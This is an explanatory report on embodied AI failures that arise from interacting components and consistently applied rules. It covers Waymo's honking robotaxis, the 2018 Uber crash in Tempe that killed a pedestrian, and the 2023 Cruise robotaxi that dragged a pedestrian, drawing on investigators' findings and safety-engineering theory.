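# Embodied AI failures that come from component interactions and consistent internal logic

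## What it means for a system to fail while its parts work

An embodied AI system, such as a driverless car, warehouse robot or delivery drone, is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses actions using software that is at least partly learned or automated, and carries them out physically. It can cause damage because a sensor fails or a brake line leaks. It can also cause damage, or at least disorder, while every part does what its makers built or trained it to do. This can happen because of how the parts combine, or because the system consistently follows a rule in a place where the rule does not fit. Most of the well-documented cases involve automated vehicles, because investigators and regulators publish more detail about their failures than about those of other robots.

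A harmless case from San Francisco has most of the features of the serious ones. In the summer of 2024, the robotaxi company Waymo rented a lot at 2nd and Harrison Streets, where its cars waited and recharged between trips. According to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*, the cars began honking at one another on 28 July, and they often did so before dawn. A neighbour, Randol White, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) that there was nobody in the lot to talk to about it. Waymo explained in CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* that it had recently added a feature to prevent low-speed collisions, which sounds the horn when another car reverses too close to a Waymo car. Waymo said the feature worked well in the city. In the lot, however, the reversing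 car was another Waymo backing into a parking space, and the parked cars around it honked, as Digital Trends reported.

Waymo updated the software at least twice, but the honking returned. Techyes' *Waymo honking san francisco parking lot depot fix not working* describes one occasion when so many cars came back at once that a line formed on the road outside. One car reversed towards those waiting behind it. The next car honked and backed away, which made the car behind it do the same, and so on down the line. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo director, later explained that the company had meant the honking for public roads, not for cars idling in a lot. Nothing in these accounts suggests a broken horn or a faulty sensor.

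### From sensing to movement

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human. Engineers usually describe its work in four stages. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a car three metres ahead that is rolling backwards. Prediction estimates what each object will do next, in this case that the car will keep rolling until it touches the bumper. Planning selects a response, such as staying put, honking or backing away. Control converts the selected movement into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The system operates in a closed loop, meaning that the cycle then repeats with sensor data that already contain the effects of the last action. In the line outside the lot, the loop ran through several cars because each car's retreat became part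 of the next car's sensor data.

The four stages are functions, and a system need not have a separate program for each. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes both Baidu's driving system, Apollo, which combines 18 learned models, and systems in which a single model is trained to turn raw sensor data into a steering angle. A learned mapping from what a robot senses to what it does is called a policy.

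Planning has to settle conflicts between aims. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo's Ludwick gives the example of a car behind a stopped delivery truck, which must not cross a double yellow line but also should not obstruct traffic. The car cannot do both. A priority rule decides which of two such aims, or which of two hazards, the system acts on first. Some priority rules are very simple. Kästner and colleagues explain that when cruise control, emergency braking and the map produce different target speeds, a designer can have the car always take the lowest.

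The planner cannot handle some situations. An aircraft autopilot can hand control back to a pilot, and *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) observes that current safety engineering usually relies on a human operator as the last resort. An empty robotaxi has no one on board to take over. Instead, it has a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping or pulling over, that is supposed to bring it to a safe state after a fault or a crash. It may also have remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere answer the vehicle's queries or suggest a path but do not steer it directly.

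*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, puts the four stages in one layer of a larger structure. Sensors, motors and operating systems lie below that layer. Detailed maps, fleet data, remote diagnostics and software updates, which cars share through the network, lie above it. Shared software lets a company correct hundreds of cars at once, but it also means that cars in the same situation tend to respond in the same way at the same time. Residents saw this when Waymo cars halted at dark traffic lights during the San Francisco blackout (Fortune, 2025).

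### Component, interaction and coherent-logic failures

A component is a part with its own function, such as hardware, software or a person in the loop. In a component failure, one part stops performing its function, and this is enough to explain the harm. In an interaction failure, the harm comes from how components combine, and no single component's fault is enough to explain it. In a coherent-logic failure, the harm comes from the system consistently following its own rules, objective or learned policy in a situation they do not fit.

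A rough way to tell them apart is to replace the suspect part with a new one of the same design. If the harm stops, a component had failed. If it continues, the cause lies in how the parts were designed to work together or in the rule.

A house, a setting that Kästner and colleagues also use, can illustrate the difference between an interaction failure and a coherent-logic failure. Suppose a heater runs whenever the room is below 21 degrees, and a separate controller opens the window whenever the room is above 19. Each device would do its job alone, but on a cold day the room can settle at 20, with the heater running and the window open for as long as the weather lasts. This is an interaction failure. Now suppose there is no window controller and the family leaves for a month. The heater keeps the empty house at 21 degrees, exactly as its rule requires. This is purely a coherent-logic failure,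 because no other device is involved.

The two kinds of failure overlap in the first version of the house, because each device consistently follows its own rule in a room where the other device has made that rule a poor one. But an interaction failure can also occur when no rule is misplaced, because small errors can add up. If a car's camera places the kerb ten centimetres further away than it is, and the steering drifts ten centimetres towards it, a car that planned to leave a gap of fifteen centimetres will hit the kerb, even though each error may be acceptable on its own.

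The honking cars belong under both headings. The horn rule was meant for streets, where a reversing car has a human driver who may not have looked. It did not fit a lot full of robotaxis, where the horn warned nobody. But the noise also depended on many cars with the same rule being close together, and its recurrence on the road depended on each car's response setting off the next.

A system's "logic" is the computation that turns sensor data into a command using stored rules or learned weights. Words such as "reasoned" in a company filing, for example in Waymo's account of its cars and school buses, describe this computation and do not imply intention. The same is true when a car is said to "ignore" a signal or a robot to "prefer" one grip to another.

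### Older accounts of the problem

The idea is older than learned software. Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in a technology that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling, and he called them system accidents. Interactive complexity means that components can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, which leaves little time to intervene. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such a system if the consequences of an accident would be extremely serious.

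Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties but reject his conclusion. They object that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds safety devices and therefore complexity. They grant that he had good examples. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off, stopped the flow of coolant and led to a partial meltdown. But designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control deliberately loosens coupling with separate sectors, narrow procedures for handing aircraft between controllers, and enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. More important for this report, they note that Perrow concentrated on accidents that start from failures, whereas working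 components can also interact in unsafe ways.

This last point is central to the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, distinguishes reliability, which is whether a part does what its specification requires, from safety, which is whether the whole system, in its surroundings, harms anyone. A system can have either property without the other. Waymo's horn feature caused a problem even though it worked reliably, while a robot arm that fails to start every second morning is unreliable but injures nobody. *System safety* (2018), a commentary on Leveson's book, quotes her conclusion: "Safety is reformulated as a control problem rather than a reliability problem." On this view, an engineer first asks what limits the system's behaviour must stay within and what enforces them. How often parts break is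 only part of the answer. STPA, the hazard analysis that grew out of Leveson's approach, therefore looks for unsafe commands and feedback between components.

Software engineers developed a similar idea from their work on telephone networks. Kästner and colleagues recount that in the early 1990s, companies were adding features to networks that mixed equipment from many manufacturers. Call forwarding sends a call elsewhere when the line is busy, while call waiting tells the person on the line that somebody else is calling. When both are active, a second call to a busy line triggers contradictory responses, even though each feature passes its own tests. Engineers call this the feature interaction problem.

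In another of their examples, one blog add-on replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and a second replaces ":]" with a smiling face. If the smiley add-on runs first, it replaces the last two characters of the weather tag, and the forecast never appears. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of add-ons. For 18 components, the number of models in Apollo, there are 153 pairs and more than 262,000 groups of two or more. Most of these groups will never cause trouble, but a developer cannot know in advance which ones will.

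Learned components make it even harder to say which part is at fault. Kästner and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Nushi and colleagues on a system that captions photographs. One model lists the objects in the picture, another composes sentences from the list, and a third ranks the sentences. For one photograph, the system produced a caption about a teddy bear on top of a computer, though there was no computer. When the researchers corrected the list by hand, the later models produced a worse caption, which mentioned a person who was not on the corrected list. Fixing one component can therefore make the whole system worse, which a theory of failure that considers only broken parts would not predict.

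### The claim that safety does not add up

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply this line of thought to robots and vehicles with learned software, including those that take instructions through a language model, in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*. They observe that researchers tend to study either the weaknesses of language models or the classic faults of computer-controlled machines. They argue that a significant class of failures fits neither description, and they make four claims.

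Their first claim is that a decision can be correct in meaning and still be physically unsafe. An instruction to grasp a fragile glass quickly makes sense, but following it may require more acceleration than friction can hold, and the glass slips. Second, the same action can have different results in different physical states. A small change in pose, contact or friction may make a safe push dangerous, so checking the action alone does little to establish that it is safe. Their third claim is that small errors in perception grow as they pass through the closed loop into decisions and movements. Systems seldom pass on how uncertain the original estimate was, so a robot may make a forceful movement based on a doubtful measurement. Finally, safety is not compositional, either over time or across the layers of a system, so steps that are each safe and justified can add up to an unsafe course of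 action.

Ma and colleagues express this last claim mathematically. Let x be the instruction and ŝ the system's estimate of the physical state. The top layer picks the goal g that scores highest given x. The planning layer then picks the best path τ given g and ŝ, and the control layer picks the best commands u given τ and ŝ. Each choice can be the best available by its own layer's measure while the resulting movement breaks a safety limit. One reason is that the instruction x enters only the first choice. If x contains a reason for care that g does not preserve, the later layers cannot recover it or take it into account. Ma and colleagues call such interfaces between layers lossy.

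The four claims are a survey's synthesis of other people's work. Ma and colleagues do not count incidents or estimate what share of failures falls into their "significant class". Feng and colleagues also conclude that analyzing components one at a time is insufficient, but theirs is a survey too, so their agreement adds less than a second set of data would. The formula proves only that locally good choices can combine badly. It does not show how often they do, which is an empirical question, and air traffic control suggests that designers can influence the frequency. The problem may not be peculiar to embodied AI, since telephone engineers met a version of it three decades earlier. In a physical system, however, components also influence one another through the world, in ways that software diagrams do not show.

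### Whether every such failure is just a bad specification

A sceptic may reply that these failures are ordinary specification errors, and that if the cars honked in the lot, somebody forgot to write that they should not. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design* (2020), a blog post on the differences between schools of safety research, attributes a similar view to Leveson. It interprets Leveson as holding that accidents always trace back to a design error, since a good design would have included a control against the hazard.

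After a failure, one can nearly always state the missing requirement in a sentence, and it looks obvious. Stating it beforehand is difficult, as the blog add-ons show. A specification saying that each add-on receives the author's original text would rule out installing two of them. If it instead allowed for any change to the text, the specification could guarantee nothing about the add-on's result. Kästner and colleagues see no better specification for either add-on until someone considers the particular combination. They go further for the automated house: a full account of how each device affects the temperature would have to include the movement of air, the layout of the rooms and the behaviour of all the other devices, and would then describe the house rather than the device.

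Blaming a failure on bad specification is less convincing when the components are learned. Developers often use machine learning because nobody can write down what makes an output correct, such as what makes a caption good, so there is no written specification to blame. Instead, they measure how often a model is right and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

Waymo's repairs are a small example of the same thing. A requirement that cars stay quiet in the company's own lots would have covered the first complaints, but not the line of cars on the public road outside, where the horn was supposed to work. Someone had to see that line form before anyone could think of the next requirement.

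The sceptic is partly right. Anyone who examines the combined system can see a requirement that appears only in the combination, and the conflict between the add-ons is obvious once both are on the same screen. In San Francisco, Waymo owned the cars that honked at each other and decided to park them side by side. One night of testing with a full lot would probably have revealed the problem.

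## Why an Uber test car did not brake for a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

Repeated testing does not always reveal such a conflict in time. By 18 March 2018, Uber's test cars had driven one loop through Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times. That evening, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes her as the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

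The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system (ADS), with lidar, radar and cameras. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had working street lamps. Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* from the same investigation, the ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

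### The last 5.6 seconds

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, where the road widens for two left-turn lanes. The ADS tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. The table, based on data that Uber gave the NTSB, lists each label, the path the ADS predicted and the planner's response.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Planner's response |
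|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Static after each change; along the left lane when the label held | None to her |
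| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Can no longer steer round her; suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

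The classification "other" meant an unknown object. The car slowed slightly until 1.2 seconds before impact because the planner had scheduled a slowdown for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. A car with nobody on board would have needed a fallback manoeuvre at that point.

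### How a new label erased her movement

The ADS predicted an object's path from a goal and the object's tracking history. The goal depended on the object's label. For example, the software normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. The tracking history was the series of positions where the sensors had already detected the object. Any object whose positions shift steadily sideways is probably crossing the road.

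When the label changed, however, the ADS stopped using the object's history from before the change and predicted its path from its goal alone. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the ADS predicted that it would stay where it was and counted it as an obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's way. Each time the label changed to "other", the ADS therefore treated the walking woman as a stationary object in the next lane. When the label stayed on "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the ADS treated her as traffic moving parallel to the car. Both predictions kept her out of the car's path, so the planner had no reason to brake.

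The central interaction in the case is between unstable labels and a prediction stage that discards an object's old positions when its label changes. Either one does little harm without the other. There is a plausible reason to discard the positions, since a new label may mean that the sensors have picked up a different object. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a study of responsibility for AI in safety-critical systems, also traces the missing collision warning to the path information that disappeared with each change of label. The sensors had measured the pedestrian's movement but the prediction did not use it, which is an extreme example of the lossy interfaces that Ma and colleagues describe.

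The loss of history may not fully explain the failure. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS kept the label "bicycle", so it built up about a second of new history. The road widths in the report imply that Herzberg was walking at roughly 1.7 metres a second, which would have moved her nearly two metres sideways in that time. Yet the ADS still predicted that she would stay in the left lane. The goal it assigned to a bicycle seems to have outweighed the sensor measurements.

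Even if the ADS had correctly labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from their measured speed, but only while it continued to label them as pedestrians. The NTSB is not entirely consistent about how this affected Herzberg. In one passage it attributes the missing pedestrian label to the absence of a crosswalk, but in another it says the ADS could identify pedestrians but not anticipate that they would jaywalk. Uber knew about the hazard. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company used motorised dummies to train them for it.

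### The one-second suppression of hard braking

The ADS did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It classed the situation as an emergency because avoiding the crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software gave no alert at its start.

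Uber told the NTSB that it had added the suppression because it was worried that the unfinished ADS would detect a hazard that was not there and make an extreme manoeuvre. The worry was reasonable, because other drivers often failed to stop behind a test car. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, although these figures do not show whether sudden braking caused any of the 25.

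The rule for what happened after the one-second delay is harder to defend, and it made the crash a coherent-logic failure as well. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the crash, the ADS braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so a slightly worse emergency led to much weaker braking. This made some sense if an attentive operator was already reaching for the brake, but not if the operator was looking elsewhere.

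*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, uses the crash to illustrate a trade-off between deciding quickly and deciding accurately, and argues that Uber had not adequately considered it. The paper also argues that a vehicle should be able to estimate how inaccurate its perception is. That idea fits the Tempe data well, because a label that changes several times in about a second is evidence of uncertainty, and a planner could respond by slowing down. The paper acknowledges that the crash was far more complex than its summary.

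### What earlier braking could have achieved

At 44 mph, the car travelled 19.7 metres a second, so it would cover about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. If it braked at a constant 7 m/s², the most that the ADS allowed, its stopping distance would be its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 19.7² ÷ 14, about 28 metres. The ADS therefore first detected the pedestrian at almost four times the distance the car needed to stop.

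At 1.2 seconds before impact, about 24 metres remained. Braking immediately at the same assumed rate would not have prevented the collision if Herzberg was still in the way, but it would have reduced the impact speed to √(19.7² − 2 × 7 × 23.6), or about 7.6 metres a second (17 mph). The ADS recorded a speed of 39 mph just before impact.

Even 17 mph is optimistic for this ADS, because the calculation assumes full braking from the first instant. Under the limit of 5 m/s³, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². If the car had obeyed that limit and started to brake at 1.2 seconds, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

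To stop in time within both of its original limits, the car had to begin braking about 41 metres away, or 2.1 seconds before impact. The ADS was still predicting then that a bicycle would continue along the left lane, so it missed its chance to stop. The suppression later removed a chance to make the crash less severe.

The Volvo could brake harder than Uber's limits allowed. Tempe police found that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of about 21.5 metres from 44 mph. In theory, the car could just have stopped in time if it had braked 1.2 seconds before impact, although a delay of little more than a tenth of a second in applying the brakes would have been too long. The collision was "unavoidable" at that point mainly because of the limits Uber had set.

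### The braking system that was switched off

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's ADS took control. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), an article on the NTSB's preliminary findings, reports that Uber said this was to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

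According to later documents, Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible for two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for prioritizing braking commands that came from both systems. This resembles the clash between call forwarding and call waiting. Uber avoided the conflict by disabling Volvo's system, but its own ADS lacked some of that system's functions, such as braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

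Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In the simulation, the driver received a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

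Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The system's pedestrian braking was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, which was about the car's speed at the time. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

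By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing on public roads, it had resolved the incompatibility by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority. Uber also removed the one-second suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms after these changes, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the report is little evidence of how the system would perform at 45 mph.

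### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

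The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The lower figure takes into account that the car was coming out of a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. Under this estimate, the driver had to brake about two seconds before impact. That seems cautious, since the police figure for braking implies that little more than one second would have been enough.

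The NTSB listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely goes wrong. The NTSB attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

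Uber's part in the crash looks larger than the phrase "contributing factors" suggests. The company had a technical system safety team but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, reasoning that a new tablet had made it easier to record events. The change let the company run more cars. Supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the camera facing each operator, but they still found 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

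Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, rejects the NTSB's ranking of causes. He argues that the operator's loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine trips around the loop, and he finds it inexplicable that the NTSB recognised this effect but still named her as the probable cause. "Inevitable" is too strong, because it would mean that no operator could have stayed attentive, and she was streaming a programme, which is more than a lapse of concentration. But the NTSB's own evidence supports much of his objection. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber relied on the operator's monitoring in the same emergencies in which its software held back the brakes.

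The NTSB's finding of "probable cause" is also not a verdict of guilt, because federal rules exclude fault and liability from its investigations. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, as Ryan et al. recount.

### Whether the crash was an interaction failure

The Tempe crash is a less clear case than the honking cars because some components performed badly. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* describes a chain of failures that starts with the AI components, which did not recognise the pedestrian, and continues with the workflow, the interface between operator and car, the operator, and finally the law. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security, calls the crash a breakdown between perceiving and acting, made worse by weak oversight.

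The perception error alone does not explain the death. The sensors detected Herzberg early and kept tracking her. The system wrongly labeled her a "vehicle" and a "bicycle", but a car must not hit those either, so a planner with a correct prediction of her path could have braked under either label. The labels were so harmful because the system discarded the history of her movement each time the label changed, and because it predicted that anything in a lane would follow that lane.

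A similar argument applies to the operator. She failed at her job, and an attentive person would probably have prevented the crash. But if the simulation is roughly right, Volvo's automatic braking would probably have prevented it too had it been on, so this test does not single her out. The replacement test from the previous section does not either. A new computer running the same software would have made the same prediction from the same sensor data. A different operator might have braked, but Uber's records show that other operators also used phones on the job.

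The crash therefore counts as an interaction failure in the sense used so far, which allows faulty components, but not under a stricter definition that requires every component to work as intended.

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company told the NTSB that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, but it also had many other changes, including the one that let it label her correctly. The test therefore does not show how much each part contributed to the crash, or whether keeping the history would have saved her if the labels had stayed wrong.

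## Why a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian under it in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody in it hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. As a fallback manoeuvre, it then tried to pull over while she was underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

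The car belonged to Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors. The most detailed technical account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired and that relied on Cruise's data and documents. Cruise (2024) released Exponent's analysis in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the published analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident.

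### Two collisions in three seconds

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the lane to the right of a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both set off across Market Street. A woman then began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

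The Cruise car's automated driving system had tracked the pedestrian for about 30 seconds before she stepped into the road. It predicted that she would leave its lane before the car arrived, so it kept accelerating. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph in the 2.6 seconds she was in that lane. Koopman argues that this may have broken a California rule requiring care around pedestrians in crosswalks.

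The ADS compared the paths it predicted for the woman and the Nissan with its own planned path, but did not check whether the two might collide with each other. Almost two seconds before they collided, their predicted paths were already consistent with a collision. Without that check, the ADS did not predict that the woman might end up back in the robotaxi's lane.

The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She was on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, then fell face down in the right lane. When she landed, the Cruise car was 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) from the point where it hit her 0.78 seconds later. By then the ADS was tracking her only intermittently, and it last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It began to steer and brake 0.25 seconds before impact because it detected something in the space ahead. The car slowed only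 from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before its front bumper hit her. Its left front wheel ran over her 0.23 seconds later.

Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had requested braking the moment she landed. Yet Exponent also concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her about 2.1 seconds before she landed. Exponent's doubts that a human driver would have avoided her are more convincing. It estimates that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only a driver at the fast end of that range who reacted to the first collision would have braked in time.

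### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise's software had a separate subsystem that detected collisions and chose how the car responded. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the response depended on who or what else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it appeared to be. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, while in others it would stay where it was.

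After detecting contact, the software first decided whether it had hit either a vulnerable road user (a person outside a vehicle) or a motor vehicle or other large object. It treated anything it could not classify as a vulnerable road user, so losing the "pedestrian" label did not affect this decision, as Exponent points out.

The software then worked out which part of the car had made contact, using the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. The tracking relied on lidar, but the woman was so close to the car and so low that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

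The software treated a side collision as less severe than a frontal one, which would have triggered an emergency stop. It instead selected an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane at the edge of the road and stops. The car was already in that lane and should not have needed to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop.

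The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and started moving again at 1.83 seconds. Cruise later told California officials that the car had made this decision on its own.

Either error alone would probably have done little harm. If the software had recognized a frontal impact, it would have ordered an emergency stop despite the bad map. If the map had been correct, the car would already have met the requirement to be in the outermost lane before stopping. The dragging was therefore an interaction failure, although the map was also defective.

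The car reached 7.7 mph as it dragged her. The resistance from her body triggered traction control, which limits wheel spin, 3.8 seconds after impact. The left rear wheel was also turning out of step with the others. At 5.8 seconds, the accumulated difference put the ADS into a "degraded state", meaning it had classed the car as no longer fully able to drive. The ADS ordered a stop, and the car came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Exponent describes this as an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that this degraded state calls for gradual slowing, which fits the three seconds it took.

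The car therefore stopped after a check for mechanical trouble, without recognizing that a person was underneath. At a meeting the next day, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise cars were programmed to keep driving for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

### The evidence that did not change the decision

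Several parts of the car registered something inconsistent with a minor side collision. The table gives times relative to when the car hit her.

| Source | What it registered | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian tracking, until 0.3 seconds before | A pedestrian close to the car's path | Tracking became intermittent and then stopped |
| Detection of occupied space, about 0.25 seconds before | Something directly ahead | The car braked and steered, but the software still recorded a side impact |
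| Anti-lock brakes, 0.23 seconds after | A disturbance as the left front wheel ran over her | The response remained a pullover |
| Left wide-angle camera, from impact to final stop | Her feet and lower legs | The ADS briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them |
| Traction control, 3.8 seconds after | Resistance to the car's movement | The pullover continued |
| Wheel-speed sensors, by 5.8 seconds after | One wheel out of step with the others | The ADS entered a degraded state and stopped the car |

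The second row shows the clearest conflict. The car braked because something was in front of it, but a quarter of a second later the software recorded a collision at the side. The collision subsystem took the location from object tracks, and the detection of occupied space did not produce an accurate track. The decision about what to do after the crash therefore lacked information that had been good enough for emergency braking. This is another case of the lossy interfaces that Ma and colleagues describe, and it resembles the Tempe crash, in which the software discarded the pedestrian's movement history when it changed the pedestrian's label.

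The published analysis redacts some of the collision subsystem's inputs, so it is unclear whether the wheel and brake signals could have affected the choice. A person watching the camera video can easily see a pair of legs beside a rear wheel, but the perception software had to recognize them as part of a pedestrian before later stages could use them as evidence of one.

Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona also had evidence of the collision, because the car sent it a three-second video within seconds. According to Koopman's timeline, staff were connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. According to notes from an internal interview, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operators whose accounts appear in those notes. But even a brief look at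 the video could have shown that the car had hit a person, which was enough reason to keep it still.

### Why pulling over is usually safer

A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, force other drivers to swerve, or block an ambulance. If many cars stop at once, they can also cause congestion, as happened during the San Francisco blackout of 2025. Pulling over avoids much of this. Cruise had another reason to avoid obstructing roads, because its robotaxis had already strained its relations with San Francisco by holding up traffic and emergency crews.

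The industry calls the intended result of a fallback manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman warns that this name is too strong. The engineering document SAE J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so another action could still be safer.

Cruise's system for handling malfunctions had five degraded states. It followed the approach engineers usually take when choosing between fallbacks, which is to have the car move less the less able it is to drive. In the first two states, the car could continue driving, with restrictions in the second if necessary. In the third, it could pull over to a safe place at the side of the road. In the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering away from dangerous places such as junctions, and in the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane.

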